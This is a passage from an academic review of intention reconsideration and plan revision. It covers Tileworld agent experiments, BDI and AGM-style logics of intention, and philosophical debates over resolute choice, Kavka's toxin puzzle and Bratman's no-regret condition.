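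Two later sets of experiments support this reading. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge compared bold and cautious agents on a 20 by 20 grid. They measured the rate of change as the number of world clock ticks per agent step. When planning was free, the bold agent did better up to about 28 ticks per step, and the cautious agent did better beyond that. Making planning take four steps hurt the cautious agent most. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 ticks, which is 12 to 48 agent steps at 20 ticks per step, so a cautious agent that needed 50 such steps to reach a hole would never get there in time.

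The bold agent won in slow worlds even when planning was free, which is odd because the cautious agent then lost no time by replanning. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it makes sense to stick to a plan when little is likely to change. Another possible explanation is that an agent that always turns towards the nearest hole takes an inefficient route around the grid. Commitment would then have some value apart from the thinking it saves. Their results don't show whether this explanation is right.

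In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack returned to the original idea of a filter with an override, using a richer version of Tileworld. The agent now had to buy fuel, could stockpile tiles and earned more for matching a tile's shape to a hole's, so it had more to think about. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

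On average, the most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was not enormous, and it was not statistically significant in the slowest world (*t* = 1.12) or the fastest (*t* = 0.71), but it was clear in between (*t* = 7.00 at a rate of 20, where the fastest was 60). Pollack explains the pattern by two effects that grow as the world speeds up. The agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them helps more. But it also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so missing a good one does more harm. In the fastest world, both agents scored so badly that commitment could hardly make a difference.

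All these agents make plans. An agent might do better without them, by calculating in advance the best step to take in every possible situation. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried this in the simplified Tileworld. On a grid of *n* by *n* squares, the agent can be on any of *n*² squares and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are *n*² × 2^(*n*²) possible situations. That makes about a million for a grid of 4 by 4 and about 10^16 for a grid of 7 by 7. They could calculate the best steps only for the smallest grids, so for larger ones they used approximations, such as an agent that considers only the three nearest holes.

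On the 7 by 7 grid, the best approximation did better than a planning agent even when planning was free. On a 20 by 20 grid, the planning agent did far better in slow worlds and was never worse in fast ones. Simari and Parsons call their approximations somewhat crude, and better ones would presumably do well on larger grids. Still, these agents had a single aim and no conflicting motives, and on the larger grid they achieved more by committing to plans than by approximating the optimal policy.

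### Deciding whether to deliberate

The designers of bold and cautious agents fix in advance how often they reconsider. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that would decide this for itself as conditions changed. They used an idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as one of the actions an agent can choose. Its value is

(utility of the action it would lead to) − (utility of the next step in the current plan) − (cost of the time it takes)

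The agent deliberates if this is positive and otherwise takes the next step.

The agent can't know what deliberation would lead to without deliberating, so it needs an estimate. In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge had it take the average distance to all the squares on the grid and divide that by the number of holes likely to have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent carried on if the hole it was heading for was closer than the result, and deliberated otherwise.

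In the experiments, a new hole appeared every 60 to 240 ticks, or every 150 on average. At 20 ticks per step, an agent that last deliberated 15 steps ago should expect two new holes. If the average distance to a square is 10 steps, the threshold for reconsidering is 5, so the agent will carry on to a target 3 steps away but look for a better one if the target is 7 steps away.

When planning took no time, this agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it scored about the same as the bold agent. Schut and Wooldridge argue that it was still better because it took far fewer steps. But the score doesn't include the number of steps, so taking fewer is an advantage only for an agent that uses up fuel or some other resource when it moves.

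They also found that the agent became less committed to its plans as planning took longer. This is surprising, because slower planning should make it deliberate less. They explain that more happens in the world during a longer period of planning, so the agent benefits from replanning sooner. But the result may instead come from the rule they used. Their general formula subtracts a penalty for time, but the comparison of distances omits it. In that comparison, longer planning only raises the number of new holes the agent expects, which makes it deliberate more.

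Cariani also objects that the average distance and the number of new holes are only two of many things that might show whether deliberation is worthwhile, and that the rule ignores how many points the holes are worth. He doubts that it helps to describe the rule as reasoning about reasoning. The agent runs a quick test on its surroundings, which one could just as well describe as responding to a few features that tend to matter.

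### Cariani's rule

A more general rule would reopen a decision whenever some alternative is sufficiently more desirable overall than the current plan. Cariani rejects this because working out how desirable the options are is what deliberation does, so the override would cost nearly as much as the process it is supposed to spare. An agent usually can't see at a glance how good an option is overall. But it can often see how good the option is in some particular respect, such as how many points a hole is worth. Cariani calls the factors that make an option more or less desirable its determinants, and proposes that an agent reopen a decision if, for at least one determinant *d* that it knows at little or no cost,

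*d*(alternative) − *d*(current plan) > τ

where each determinant has its own threshold τ. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only determinant.

The alternative must also answer the same question as the current plan. When Ruth's friends invite her to dinner, the invitation competes with her answer to what to do on Friday evening. If she had no plans, she would consider the invitation in the ordinary way, without an override. Cariani adds that the agent doesn't need to know how it arrives at its preferences. It could use a rough model of its own utility function to decide when to deliberate, and the function itself when it deliberates.

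Suppose the agent on its way to hole A has two determinants, points and walking distance (the denominator of the likely-value formula), with thresholds of 5 points and 5 steps. The table also includes a hole D, which is 2 steps away and needs two tiles, one from 2 steps away and one from 1 step away.

| Hole | Points | Walking distance | Likely value | Reopens on points alone | Reopens under Cariani's rule |
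|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 12 | 12 | 1 | | |
| B | 20 | 30 | 0.67 | yes | yes |
| C | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | no | yes |
| D | 16 | 8 | 2 | no | no |

Under Cariani's rule, the agent deliberates about C, which it missed under the points-based rule, because C saves 6 steps. But it still wastes time on B, and it misses D, the best hole, because D is only 4 points and 4 steps better than A. An option that is much better in one respect triggers the rule even if it is terrible in the others, while one that is moderately better in every respect may not. The agent could catch D by treating points per step as a further determinant, but that is the likely value itself, so it would be deliberating about every hole. Cariani has not yet tested his rule in simulations, but he thinks doing so is urgent.

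The example also shows that an agent can have a single utility function and still make choices that no utility function over holes fits. When it deliberates, this agent ranks holes by one number. But on its way to A it will turn aside for C and not for D, and if it were choosing between C and D from scratch, it would pick D. If each choice is read as a preference, the agent prefers C to A, A to D, and D to C, which violates transitivity. This happens because the agent doesn't consider every option, not because its motives conflict. One could still find a utility function for it by counting "D when already heading for A" as a different outcome from "D when starting afresh", but that function would no longer describe what the agent wants from a hole.

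### When motives conflict

Suppose Ruth scores an evening for progress on the grant and for company, then adds the two scores. Work gets 9 for progress and 0 for company, while dinner gets 2 and 6, so work wins by 9 to 8. But if her threshold for reconsidering is 5 points on each measure, the invitation to dinner reopens the question, because dinner scores 6 points higher for company. Under Cariani's rule, she must therefore reconsider a decision that her overall ranking supports.

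A rule that reopens a decision whenever the options differ in some respect by more than the threshold for that respect will often reopen the decisions of anyone with conflicting motives. A person's motives conflict over two options only if each option is better in some respect. The stronger the conflict, the larger these differences tend to be, and the more likely one is to exceed its threshold. The rule therefore tends to reopen the decisions that were hard to make.

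An artificial agent with fixed scores loses only a little time by reopening the decision, because it adds up the same numbers and gets 9 and 8 again. Ruth's numbers may change. If she is craving company by Friday afternoon, she may give dinner 8 for company instead of 6, and dinner then wins by 10 to 9. Her other assessments may also shift once she starts leaning towards dinner, as the students' assessments of the libel suit did before they reached a verdict. Bratman and colleagues designed the override for an agent that loses only time by deliberating, but reopening the question can change Ruth's answer even when she has no new information.

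Cariani describes the trigger as a new prospect, but his formal definition covers any option that conflicts with the plan and beats it by enough in one respect, even one the agent has already considered and rejected. If Ruth compared the two evenings on Monday and chose to work, dinner would still be 6 points better for company a minute later, and she would have to decide again. The agent in Tileworld could likewise reopen its choice at every tick because of a hole it had just rejected.

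One repair is to let an option reopen a decision only if something about the option has changed since the agent last considered it. An invitation that Ruth foresaw would then not reopen her decision, but news that the funder had extended the deadline would. This rule leaves open which changes in desire count. If they all do, the craving Ruth expected when she made her decision will be enough to reopen it. But some changes in desire are good reasons to reconsider, as when Cariani's theatregoer stops enjoying musicals. A rule that ignored every such change would have the theatregoer keep planning trips to shows they no longer like.

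Ruth could instead set her thresholds to suit the temptations she expects. Cariani lets each determinant have its own threshold, and mentions that thresholds might also vary with time or circumstances. If Ruth raised the threshold for company to 9 on Fridays, even a strong craving would not reopen the question, but an emergency or an extended deadline still could. Bratman thinks of such a disposition as a habit, which we should assess by how well it generally serves the person who has it. Whether that makes it rational to keep a resolution against what one now prefers is a separate question. To choose the right threshold, Ruth would have to weigh the good opportunities she would miss against the evenings she would otherwise give up by mistake. On Monday she would count going out for an 8 as a mistake, but on Friday, when dinner scores 10, she would not.

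## How one changed intention alters the rest of a plan

If Ruth decides on Friday to go to dinner instead of writing, her decision also affects her plans for the weekend. Suppose she had planned to send her colleague a draft of her application on Saturday and to go walking on Sunday, once the application was finished. She believed that a draft would exist by Saturday only because she intended to write it on Friday. Once she gives up that intention, she no longer has a reason to hold that belief or to keep her plan for Saturday. She may also have to cancel the walk if she now needs Sunday for writing. But she has no reason to cancel a haircut on Monday, because it doesn't depend on when she writes the draft.

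Whatever made her reopen the decision, she has to work out which of her other intentions she should drop. Logicians and computer scientists have studied this problem mostly for BDI agents, artificial agents that store beliefs, desires and intentions separately, as Bratman's theory suggests.

### Persistent goals

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990) defined intention in terms of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if she wants *p* to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and will go on wanting it until she believes either that it is true or that it never will be. An agent *x* then intends an action *a* if

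INTEND(*x*, *a*) = P-GOAL(*x*, DONE(*x*, BEL(*x*, HAPPENS *a*)?; *a*))

The question mark stands for a test and the semicolon for "followed by". Ruth intends to send the application if she has a persistent goal of having sent it immediately after believing she was about to send it. The test excludes accidents, such as sending it by leaning on the keyboard.

The definition makes intentions very durable. On Friday afternoon, Ruth believes neither that she has done the work nor that she never will, so a persistent goal would still be in place. If she loses the goal anyway, it was never persistent, and on a strict reading she never intended to work. Cohen and Levesque also allow a goal to depend on some further reason, so the agent can drop the goal if she stops believing that the reason holds. But van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) point out in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* that Cohen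 and Levesque don't analyse what these reasons might be. Later logicians found the definition unwieldy, and most of them treated intention as a basic notion instead.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991) were among them. They distinguished three strategies by when the agent lets go of an intention.

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | she believes she has achieved it |
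| Single-minded | she believes she has achieved it, or no longer believes that she can |
| Open-minded | she believes she has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal |

If the funder closes down on Thursday, Ruth keeps writing under blind commitment but stops under single-minded commitment. If she simply wants dinner more by Friday, she still stays at home under single-minded commitment. Under open-minded commitment she goes out, provided that finishing the application is no longer one of her goals. Open-minded commitment therefore allows for a change of motive, but Rao and Georgeff's condition doesn't explain how one goal displaces another. All three strategies also deal with one intention at a time, so they don't determine what happens to her plans for Saturday.

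### Beliefs that rest on intentions

A planner that stores all its beliefs together can get stuck making and deleting the same plan. In 1982 Drew McDermott imagined a problem solver called Dudley, who learns that a train is about to hit Nell, who is tied to the tracks. Dudley makes a plan to rescue her and, expecting it to work, records that she will be safe. But if she is going to be safe, he has no reason to rescue her, so he deletes the plan. Without the plan, he again expects the train to hit her, so he makes the plan again, and the cycle repeats endlessly.

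Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge (2007) developed a theory of how agents revise intentions together with beliefs. It separates strong beliefs, which do not depend on the agent's intentions, from weak beliefs, which assume that the agent will carry out those intentions. Dudley's belief that Nell is in danger unless someone helps is a strong belief, and his belief that she will be safe is a weak one. He should plan from his strong beliefs. Van der Hoek and colleagues gave their rules largely as operations on stored formulas, and did not try to show that the rules correspond to some ordering of the ways the world might be.

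Van Zee and colleagues try to show how changing one intention alters the rest of a plan. They build on a proposal by Yoav Shoham (2009), who compares the problem to managing a database. A planner decides what to do and adds to two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions, which must stay consistent with each other.

An intention in this theory is a pair (*a*, *t*), meaning that the agent will do action *a* at time *t*. It can intend at most one action for each moment. The strong beliefs, *SB*, state which courses of action are possible and what would follow from each. If *I* is the set of intentions, the weak beliefs are

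*WB*(*SB*, *I*) = Cn(*SB* ∪ {do(*a*)ₜ : (*a*, *t*) ∈ *I*})

Cn stands for everything that follows logically. The agent adds to its strong beliefs the assumption that it will do everything it intends, then works out what follows. When an intention changes, it works this out again from the start, so it doesn't have to search for beliefs that are no longer supported.

An agent that intends an action believes that the action's results will follow. It need not believe that the action's preconditions will hold, as long as it doesn't believe that they won't. Ruth can intend to take the train to Edinburgh, and plan what to do there, without believing there are tickets left. If she learns that the train is sold out, she has to drop the intention. This lets an agent make plans before it has settled the details, as Bratman thinks people do.

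### When intentions are coherent

The agent's intentions also have to be possible together, which turned out to be hard to define. An earlier definition required some possible course of events in which the precondition of every intended action holds at the right time. Van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, show the problem with the example of someone who has enough money for a workshop or for the conference that follows it, but not for both. If she stays at home during the workshop, she could have paid for it when it began and can still pay for the conference, so both preconditions hold at the right times. The definition therefore counts her intentions as coherent even if she intends to go to both.

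The remedy is to give a whole sequence of actions its own precondition, which holds only if the agent can do all of them in turn. Where there is a gap between two intended actions, it is enough that some action could fill it. For a robot that intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2, the condition is

Cohere(*I*) = ◇₀ ⋁ₓ pre(food, *x*, equip)₀

This means that, as of time 0, it is possible to buy food, take some action (*x*), and then buy equipment. Beliefs and intentions are coherent if the strong beliefs do not rule this out.

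Coherence is a weak requirement because it requires only that the intentions be jointly possible. On Monday Ruth thought she had a 10 per cent chance of going to dinner and still getting the application in on time, so she could coherently have intended both. Van Zee and colleagues suggest that a future version could require the probability of Cohere(*I*) to exceed some threshold.

### Adding an intention

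The rules for changing intentions are modeled on AGM theory, a set of rules for changing beliefs that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The agent first revises its strong beliefs without considering its intentions, which prevents it from adopting beliefs because they suit its plans. It then revises its intentions. Let ψ be a formula that sums up the strong beliefs, *i* the new intention, and *I*′ the resulting set of intentions.

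- **P1.** The result is coherent: (ψ, *I*′) is coherent.
- **P2.** The agent adopts the new intention if it is possible on its own: if (ψ, {*i*}) is coherent, then *i* ∈ *I*′.
- **P3.** If the new intention fits with all the old ones, the agent keeps everything: if (ψ, *I* ∪ {*i*}) is coherent, then *I* ∪ {*i*} ⊆ *I*′.
- **P4.** The agent adds nothing else: *I*′ ⊆ *I* ∪ {*i*}.
- **P5.** The agent drops nothing that it could have kept: if *I*′ ⊂ *I*″ ⊆ *I* ∪ {*i*}, then (ψ, *I*″) is not coherent.

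Van Zee and colleagues apply the rules to a household robot, Bobby, which has enough money to buy food or cleaning equipment, but not both. Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and to cook at time 1, so *I* = {(food, 0), (cook, 1)}. It then receives the intention to buy equipment at time 1. Bobby can afford the equipment if it buys nothing else, so P2 requires it to adopt the new intention. It must drop the intention to buy food, because it can't afford both, and the intention to cook, because it can do only one thing at time 1. The only possible result is *I*′ = {(equip, 1)}. Bobby's strong beliefs don't change, but it no longer believes that it will have food, and it now believes that it will have cleaning equipment.

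In this example, Bobby drops the cooking because of a timing clash, not for lack of food. Losing one intention can also undermine another. Suppose Bobby had planned to cook at time 2 and believed that it could not cook without first buying food. Buying equipment at time 1 would no longer clash in time with cooking, but Bobby cannot pay for both equipment and food, so no possible course of events includes both buying equipment and cooking. Bobby therefore has to drop the cooking along with the food purchase. If it had also planned to water the plants at time 3, P5 would require it to keep that intention, just as Ruth keeps her haircut.

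An agent that revises its plans one change at a time can give up more than it needs to. In another of van Zee and colleagues' examples, someone intends to go to the dentist and then to eat. She learns that she can't eat after seeing the dentist, and also decides to go to the cinema at the time she had planned to eat. If she considers both changes together, she drops the meal and keeps the dentist. If she first considers only that she can't eat after the dentist, the rules let her keep the meal and drop the dentist. The cinema then replaces the meal, so she has dropped both when she only needed to drop the meal.

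### What the representation theorem says

Van Zee and colleagues prove a theorem similar in kind to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about utility functions, but for agents that revise their beliefs and intentions. An agent obeys the AGM rules for beliefs together with P1 to P5 if and only if one can describe its revisions by two things. One is a ranking of all the ways the world might be, from most to least plausible, written ≤ψ. The other is a selection function, γ, which picks out the intentions that survive. When the agent learns φ and adopts *i*, the results are

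Mod(ψ′) = min(Mod(φ), ≤ψ)

*I*′ = γ(Mod(ψ′), *i*)

where Mod(φ) is the set of ways the world might be if φ is true. The agent's new strong beliefs describe the most plausible of these, and the selection function then chooses among its intentions in the light of the new beliefs. The theorem covers plans up to some fixed last moment, because a single formula can't describe an endless future.

The part about beliefs is informative because it derives a ranking from rules that don't mention one. The part about intentions is much less informative, because the five conditions on the selection function match P1 to P5 one for one. The theorem doesn't show that an agent obeying the rules chooses as if it ranked its aims.

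The agent needs such a ranking when the rules allow more than one result. Suppose Bobby intends to buy both food and equipment, thinking it can afford them, and then learns that it can afford only one. P1 to P5 allow it to keep either. To get a definite answer, van Zee and colleagues go through the old intentions in order of time and keep each one that still fits. Bobby keeps the food, because it had planned to buy that first. By the same procedure, an agent would keep a trivial errand on Tuesday and drop a job interview on Wednesday if it couldn't do both.

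### Robbing a bank

Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0, adopts the intention to buy equipment at time 2, and is able to rob a bank at time 1. The robbery would let it pay for both, so the two intentions are coherent and P3 requires Bobby to keep them. If robbing the bank is the only way to pay for both, the weak beliefs imply that Bobby will rob it, even though Bobby never decided to do so and may want to avoid it whatever the circumstances.

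Van Zee and colleagues propose adding a strong belief that Bobby will not rob a bank in any possible future or, for a more lasting solution, removing robbery from its list of actions. They say Bobby will then not adopt the second purchase, but this doesn't follow from their rules. Bobby can still afford the equipment if it gives up the food, so P2 requires it to buy the equipment and drop the food.

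The remedy also has to represent Bobby's unwillingness to rob a bank as an inability, because the theory includes no desires. This is awkward in a theory that keeps strong beliefs free of wishful thinking. It would also misdescribe most people's motives. Ruth could finish the application and still go to dinner if she stayed up all night afterwards. She knows this and would rather not, but the strength of her reluctance depends on what she would gain.

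### The newest intention wins

P2 gives the new intention priority over all the old ones, even if the agent has to drop them all. If Bobby's owner asks for food and then for equipment, Bobby buys equipment, but if the requests come in the opposite order, Bobby buys food. No single ranking of the two purchases accounts for both results, because Bobby's choice depends on which request came last.

Once Ruth intends on Friday to go to dinner, she can use the rules to work out what to do about Saturday, but they don't help her decide whether to go. If she changed her mind again at six o'clock, the same rules would restore the evening's work and cancel dinner. A change in her desires can affect her plans only by first producing a new intention, and the theory doesn't cover that step. If her intentions are coherent and she receives no new belief or intention, P3 and P4 require her to keep her intentions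 unchanged, however little she still wants to carry them out.

Van Zee and colleagues chose these limits deliberately. As is usual in AGM theory, they assume that some other process has already decided whether to accept the new item. They left goals out to keep the analysis simple, but acknowledge that goals are central to the problem, since an agent that knows why it intended something can look for another way to achieve its goal. P4 does not allow this. In the story that opens their paper, an earlier version of Bobby has agreed to shop at two o'clock and cook at six, but at noon it starts a three-hour cleaning job, so there is no dinner. An agent that followed P1 to P5 would realise at noon that it had to drop the shopping and therefore the cooking. But it could not move the shopping to three o'clock unless its planner proposed that as a new intention.

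### Repairing a plan

Some theories let the agent change how it pursues a goal instead of dropping it. *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents* (Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues, 2012) describes an agent with $1,700 that intends to buy a laptop and a printer. It has chosen a Sony laptop, which may cost up to $1,700, and the printer will cost $300 to $500. If the agent could only drop intentions, it would have to give up one purchase to be sure of the other. But a Lenovo laptop costs at most $1,000, so the agent can switch to that and be sure of affording both.

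Shapiro and colleagues prefer revisions that leave the agent with intentions it could carry out in more circumstances, that preserve more of its goals, and that change its means less. These preferences can conflict. When the agent can only drop intentions, Shapiro and colleagues put success in more circumstances ahead of the number of goals, which makes the agent cautious. The opposite order would make it bold, since it would keep both purchases and hope for low prices. Under either order, they count goals without weighing them, so Ruth would preserve more goals by dropping the grant than by dropping a haircut and a walk. Shapiro and colleagues also leave open when and why an agent should revise its intentions.

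*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies how far a change should spread when a user changes their mind partway through a task. An AI agent might search for hotels, filter the results by location, and then filter them by rating. It can later keep, patch, or discard the result of each step. If the user asks it to check the reviews as well, all three results are still good. If the user instead wants to be near the airport, the results of the location filter are out of date. The results of the rating filter are also out of date, even though the user still wants the same rating, because the filter was applied to hotels in the wrong place.

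No rule that considers each step separately can always decide correctly which results to keep. The rating filter looks the same whether or not the list it used is out of date, so a fixed rule will sometimes either keep bad results or discard good ones. Chowdhury proves this and then tests an alternative, in which a language model classifies the user's change once and an ordinary program traces the consequences. In 1,080 simulated travel tasks, keeping every result gave the wrong answer a third of the time. A model that judged each step separately made no such errors, but achieved only 44 per cent of the possible savings over starting again. Classifying the change once achieved 90 per cent on a sample with reworded requests.

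The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that used artificial requests. The method also requires a record of what each step depended on, which people rarely keep. Ruth may not remember that she agreed to walk on Sunday only because she expected to have finished by then. Discarding a step doesn't always undo it either. For example, her colleague has already spent Thursday on the budget figures. Chowdhury's agent considers the effort of redoing work, but it doesn't weigh one goal against another, because the user has already chosen the goals.

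### Priorities among goals

An agent can choose which intentions to keep by priority rather than by which is newest. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) adopts an account that Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance published in 2010. In this account, an agent ranks all its goals and recomputes its intentions from the ranking in each new situation. It starts with the highest goal and adds each lower one that is compatible with those it has already accepted.

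Suppose Ruth's goals are, in order of priority, to submit the application on time, to have dinner with her friends, and to ring her sister. If dinner would make the application late, she skips it and intends the other two. When the funder extends the deadline, she goes through the list again, and this time dinner fits. The dinner goal stayed on her list throughout, and the order in which she acquired her goals makes no difference. Under van Zee and colleagues' rules, by contrast, a dropped intention stays dropped until the planner proposes it again.

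A single utility function can describe this agent while its priorities stay the same. If the application is worth 4, dinner 2 and the call 1, Ruth chooses the achievable combination with the highest total. Before the extension, the application and the call give 5, and dinner and the call give 3. Afterwards she can have all three, for a total of 7. Each value is larger than the sum of those below it, so the values reproduce the ranking and no number of lower goals can outweigh a higher one. Most people's priorities are less strict than this.

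Other designers use priorities to allocate time. In *Real-Time BDI Agents* (2022), a desire becomes an active goal when the agent believes that its preconditions hold, and a scheduler then orders the resulting tasks by deadline and priority. The designer or user has to supply the priorities. But Ruth puts the application first on Monday and dinner first on Friday, so a theory that starts from a fixed ranking needs someone to choose which day's ranking to use.

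*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) applies the same kind of rules to the ranking itself. Suppose Ruth prefers dinner to a film and a film to work, and then comes to prefer work to dinner. If she kept both old preferences, the three would form a circle, so she has to give up at least one. If she keeps her preference for a film over work, her new order is film, work, dinner. If she keeps her preference for dinner over a film, it is work, dinner, film. The paper proposes that she also ranks the comparisons themselves, and that this ranking determines which one survives. We can also infer from her final order which comparison mattered more to her.

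The paper suggests that such a ranking might represent conflicts such as akrasia, moral commitments and preferences about one's own preferences. But it starts with a new preference and examines how the others should adjust. On Friday afternoon, Ruth judges work better than dinner but craves dinner more, and she hasn't yet settled which of these two preferences her others should adjust to.

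## Whether it is rational to keep a resolution against a present preference

At six o'clock on Friday, Ruth would rather have dinner with her friends than work, and she may also have come to think that dinner is the better choice. Three claims about her are each plausible:

1. It is rational for a person to do what she now prefers and now judges best.
2. Ruth now prefers dinner and judges it best.
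3. It would be irrational for Ruth to break her resolution and go to dinner.

These claims can't all be true, because the first two imply that going to dinner is rational. Hinchman (2017) describes the difficulty in terms of intention. By deciding on Monday to work on Friday, Ruth seems to make it rational to follow through, even if she would drop the plan if she reconsidered it on Friday. But she has to act on Friday, so why shouldn't her view of the options at that moment settle what is rational for her?

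### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Always acting on one's present preference can be costly when a choice has two steps. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, describes someone who would like to watch one episode of a television series in her coffee break, but who will want a second once she has seen the first. Ruth is in the same position if her friends are meeting for a drink at five and going on to dinner at six. At five, and again on Saturday, she ranks the possible evenings like this:

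a drink, then work > work all evening > a drink, then dinner

At six her ranking is different:

a drink, then dinner > a drink, then work > work all evening

What she does depends on what kind of chooser she is.

| Chooser | What she expects at five | What she does | How she ranks the result on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | She will leave at six | Has the drink and stays for dinner | Worst |
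| Sophisticated | She would stay for dinner | Works all evening | Second best |
| Resolute | She will leave at six because she has resolved to | Has the drink and goes home to work | Best |

A sophisticated chooser picks the best plan that she will actually follow, one of the two courses Strotz recommended. If Ruth chooses this way, she acts on her preferences at every step but misses the drink, even though at five, at six and on Saturday she prefers a drink followed by work to working all evening. Thoma compares this to paying for a commitment device. Ruth gives up the drink to avoid staying for dinner, and she would not have had to give it up if she had been able to leave at six.

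The idea of resolute choice comes from Edward McClennen (1990). In Liberman's summary (*Reconsidering Resolutions*, 2016), a resolute chooser commits herself to the plan that seems best at the outset and sticks to it even if it later stops seeming best.

Only the resolute chooser's choices fit one utility function over evenings. She has a drink and then works if she can, and she would rather work all evening than go to dinner. The sophisticated chooser works all evening when dinner is on offer, but if her friends cancelled dinner, she would go for the drink and then come home to work. Her choice therefore changes when an option she wouldn't have taken is removed. The naive chooser ends up at dinner, but if her friends had made her decide at five between dinner and working all evening, she would have worked. No fixed ranking of the three evenings produces either pattern.

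This doesn't show that resolute choice is rational, because someone could be perfectly consistent in following a bad plan to the end. In the lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) objects that resolute choice leaves the person too little to do at the time of action, so that she resembles a machine locked into its plan.

### Gauthier's test

In 1994 the philosopher David Gauthier proposed judging ways of deliberating, rather than single choices, by how well they serve a person's preferences. On this view, an action is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it, even if another action would serve her preferences better at the time. Philosophers call this a two-tier account.

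Thoma explains it with an example that goes back to Hume. Two farmers would each benefit from help with the harvest, and farmer A's crop ripens first. Once B has helped him, A would rather not return the favour. If A always acts on his present preferences, he won't help B. B can foresee this, so both farmers harvest alone. A would do better if he could sincerely assure B that he will help, but he can do that only if he is someone who would keep his word. Gauthier therefore thinks that A should keep an assurance unless keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never given it.

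At six, Ruth can apply the same test to her resolution. Without a resolution, a sophisticated Ruth would have stayed home and worked all evening. Even at six, she prefers having a drink and then going home to work over working at home all evening. Keeping the resolution therefore leaves her better off than never having made it, so she should leave.

Thoma objects that the farmers' preferences stay the same throughout, whereas Ruth's change. A way of deliberating that will make her leave at six best serves her preferences at five, but one that lets her stay best serves her preferences at six. We can't say which is best for her without first deciding which preferences to judge by, and that was the original question. Gauthier later had doubts about extending the test to temptation.

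The test also does not justify Ruth in keeping her resolution in the simpler case with no drink, where she resolves on Monday to work and on Friday must choose between work and dinner. On Friday she prefers dinner, and without the resolution she would have gone. Keeping the resolution therefore leaves her worse off, by her present preferences, than never having made it, so under the test she may break it. Most ordinary temptations are like this, so Gauthier's test justifies resisting only in special cases.

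### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in 1983 that makes resolute choice look less attractive. In the version in *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010), a billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind and not drink the toxin.

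A sophisticated chooser foresees that by the afternoon she will already either have the money or not, and that drinking will only make her ill. She also accepts what Bratman calls the linking principle, that a person shouldn't form an intention that she believes she ought to abandon when the time comes. So she can't rationally intend to drink the toxin, and she gets nothing. A resolute chooser forms the intention, receives the million and drinks. Her choice passes Gauthier's test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

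A naive chooser might do best. If she doesn't notice that she will have no reason to drink, she can adopt the plan at midnight, collect the money and then change her mind. But the lack of a reason is hard to miss after the billionaire has explained the terms.

On Gauthier's view, it is rational to drink the toxin and become ill for nothing once the money is safe. A sophisticated chooser avoids this, but has to turn down a million dollars that a less rational person could have. The puzzle therefore refutes neither view, but anyone who defends resoluteness in general must accept drinking the toxin. Bratman looks for a more limited defence, on which Ruth can rationally resist dinner but nobody should drink the toxin.

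### Habits and regret

Bratman, who began with people who do not reconsider, also gives a two-tier account, in which reconsideration is a matter of habit. If Ruth's habit of leaving decisions alone generally serves her well, it's rational for her not to reopen Monday's decision on Friday, even if reopening it would have helped on this occasion. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, lists the advantages Bratman sees in such habits. They save time and effort, and they let a person benefit from what she has already done towards her goal. By Friday, for example, a colleague has prepared the budget figures, which makes it more worthwhile for Ruth to continue the application.

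But suppose Ruth does reconsider, and finds that she prefers dinner. Bratman (2005) says in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* that her earlier decision still puts the burden of proof on the alternative, provided that she doesn't distrust how she made that decision. Normally, though, a clear preference for the alternative is enough to meet that burden, since people base their intentions on their preferences. Bratman calls sticking to a policy regardless "policy worship", a phrase he adapts from J. J. C. Smart, who accused some utilitarians of "rule worship" because they would follow a generally useful rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good.

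Bratman's solution is the no-regret condition, which he set out in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, first published in 1998. It can be rational to keep a resolution against a present preference if two things are true:

- if the person keeps it, she will be glad of it at the end of the plan;
- if she breaks it, she will regret it at the end of the plan.

Ruth meets both conditions, because by Saturday she again prefers to have worked. Someone who has the million and doesn't drink the toxin won't regret that the next day, so the condition about regret doesn't support drinking it. That person also has the same preference at midnight, in the afternoon and the day after, which is to have the money without being ill.

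Bratman argues that a person's attitude on Saturday can count on Friday, even if her attitude on Monday does not, because someone who makes plans cares about her future and normally identifies with how she will see things then. If she knows she would regret acting on a preference, that preference can therefore lose its usual authority over what she should do.

Holton argues that a resolution can be worth keeping even when it doesn't meet the condition. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara. Whenever he is with one of them, he is convinced she is the one and vows to stay with her, and both women are losing trust in him. It would clearly be rational for him to commit to one of them and stick to it. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret his choice whichever woman he ends up with, and if he is discontented, he will never be glad of it, so the condition fails either way.

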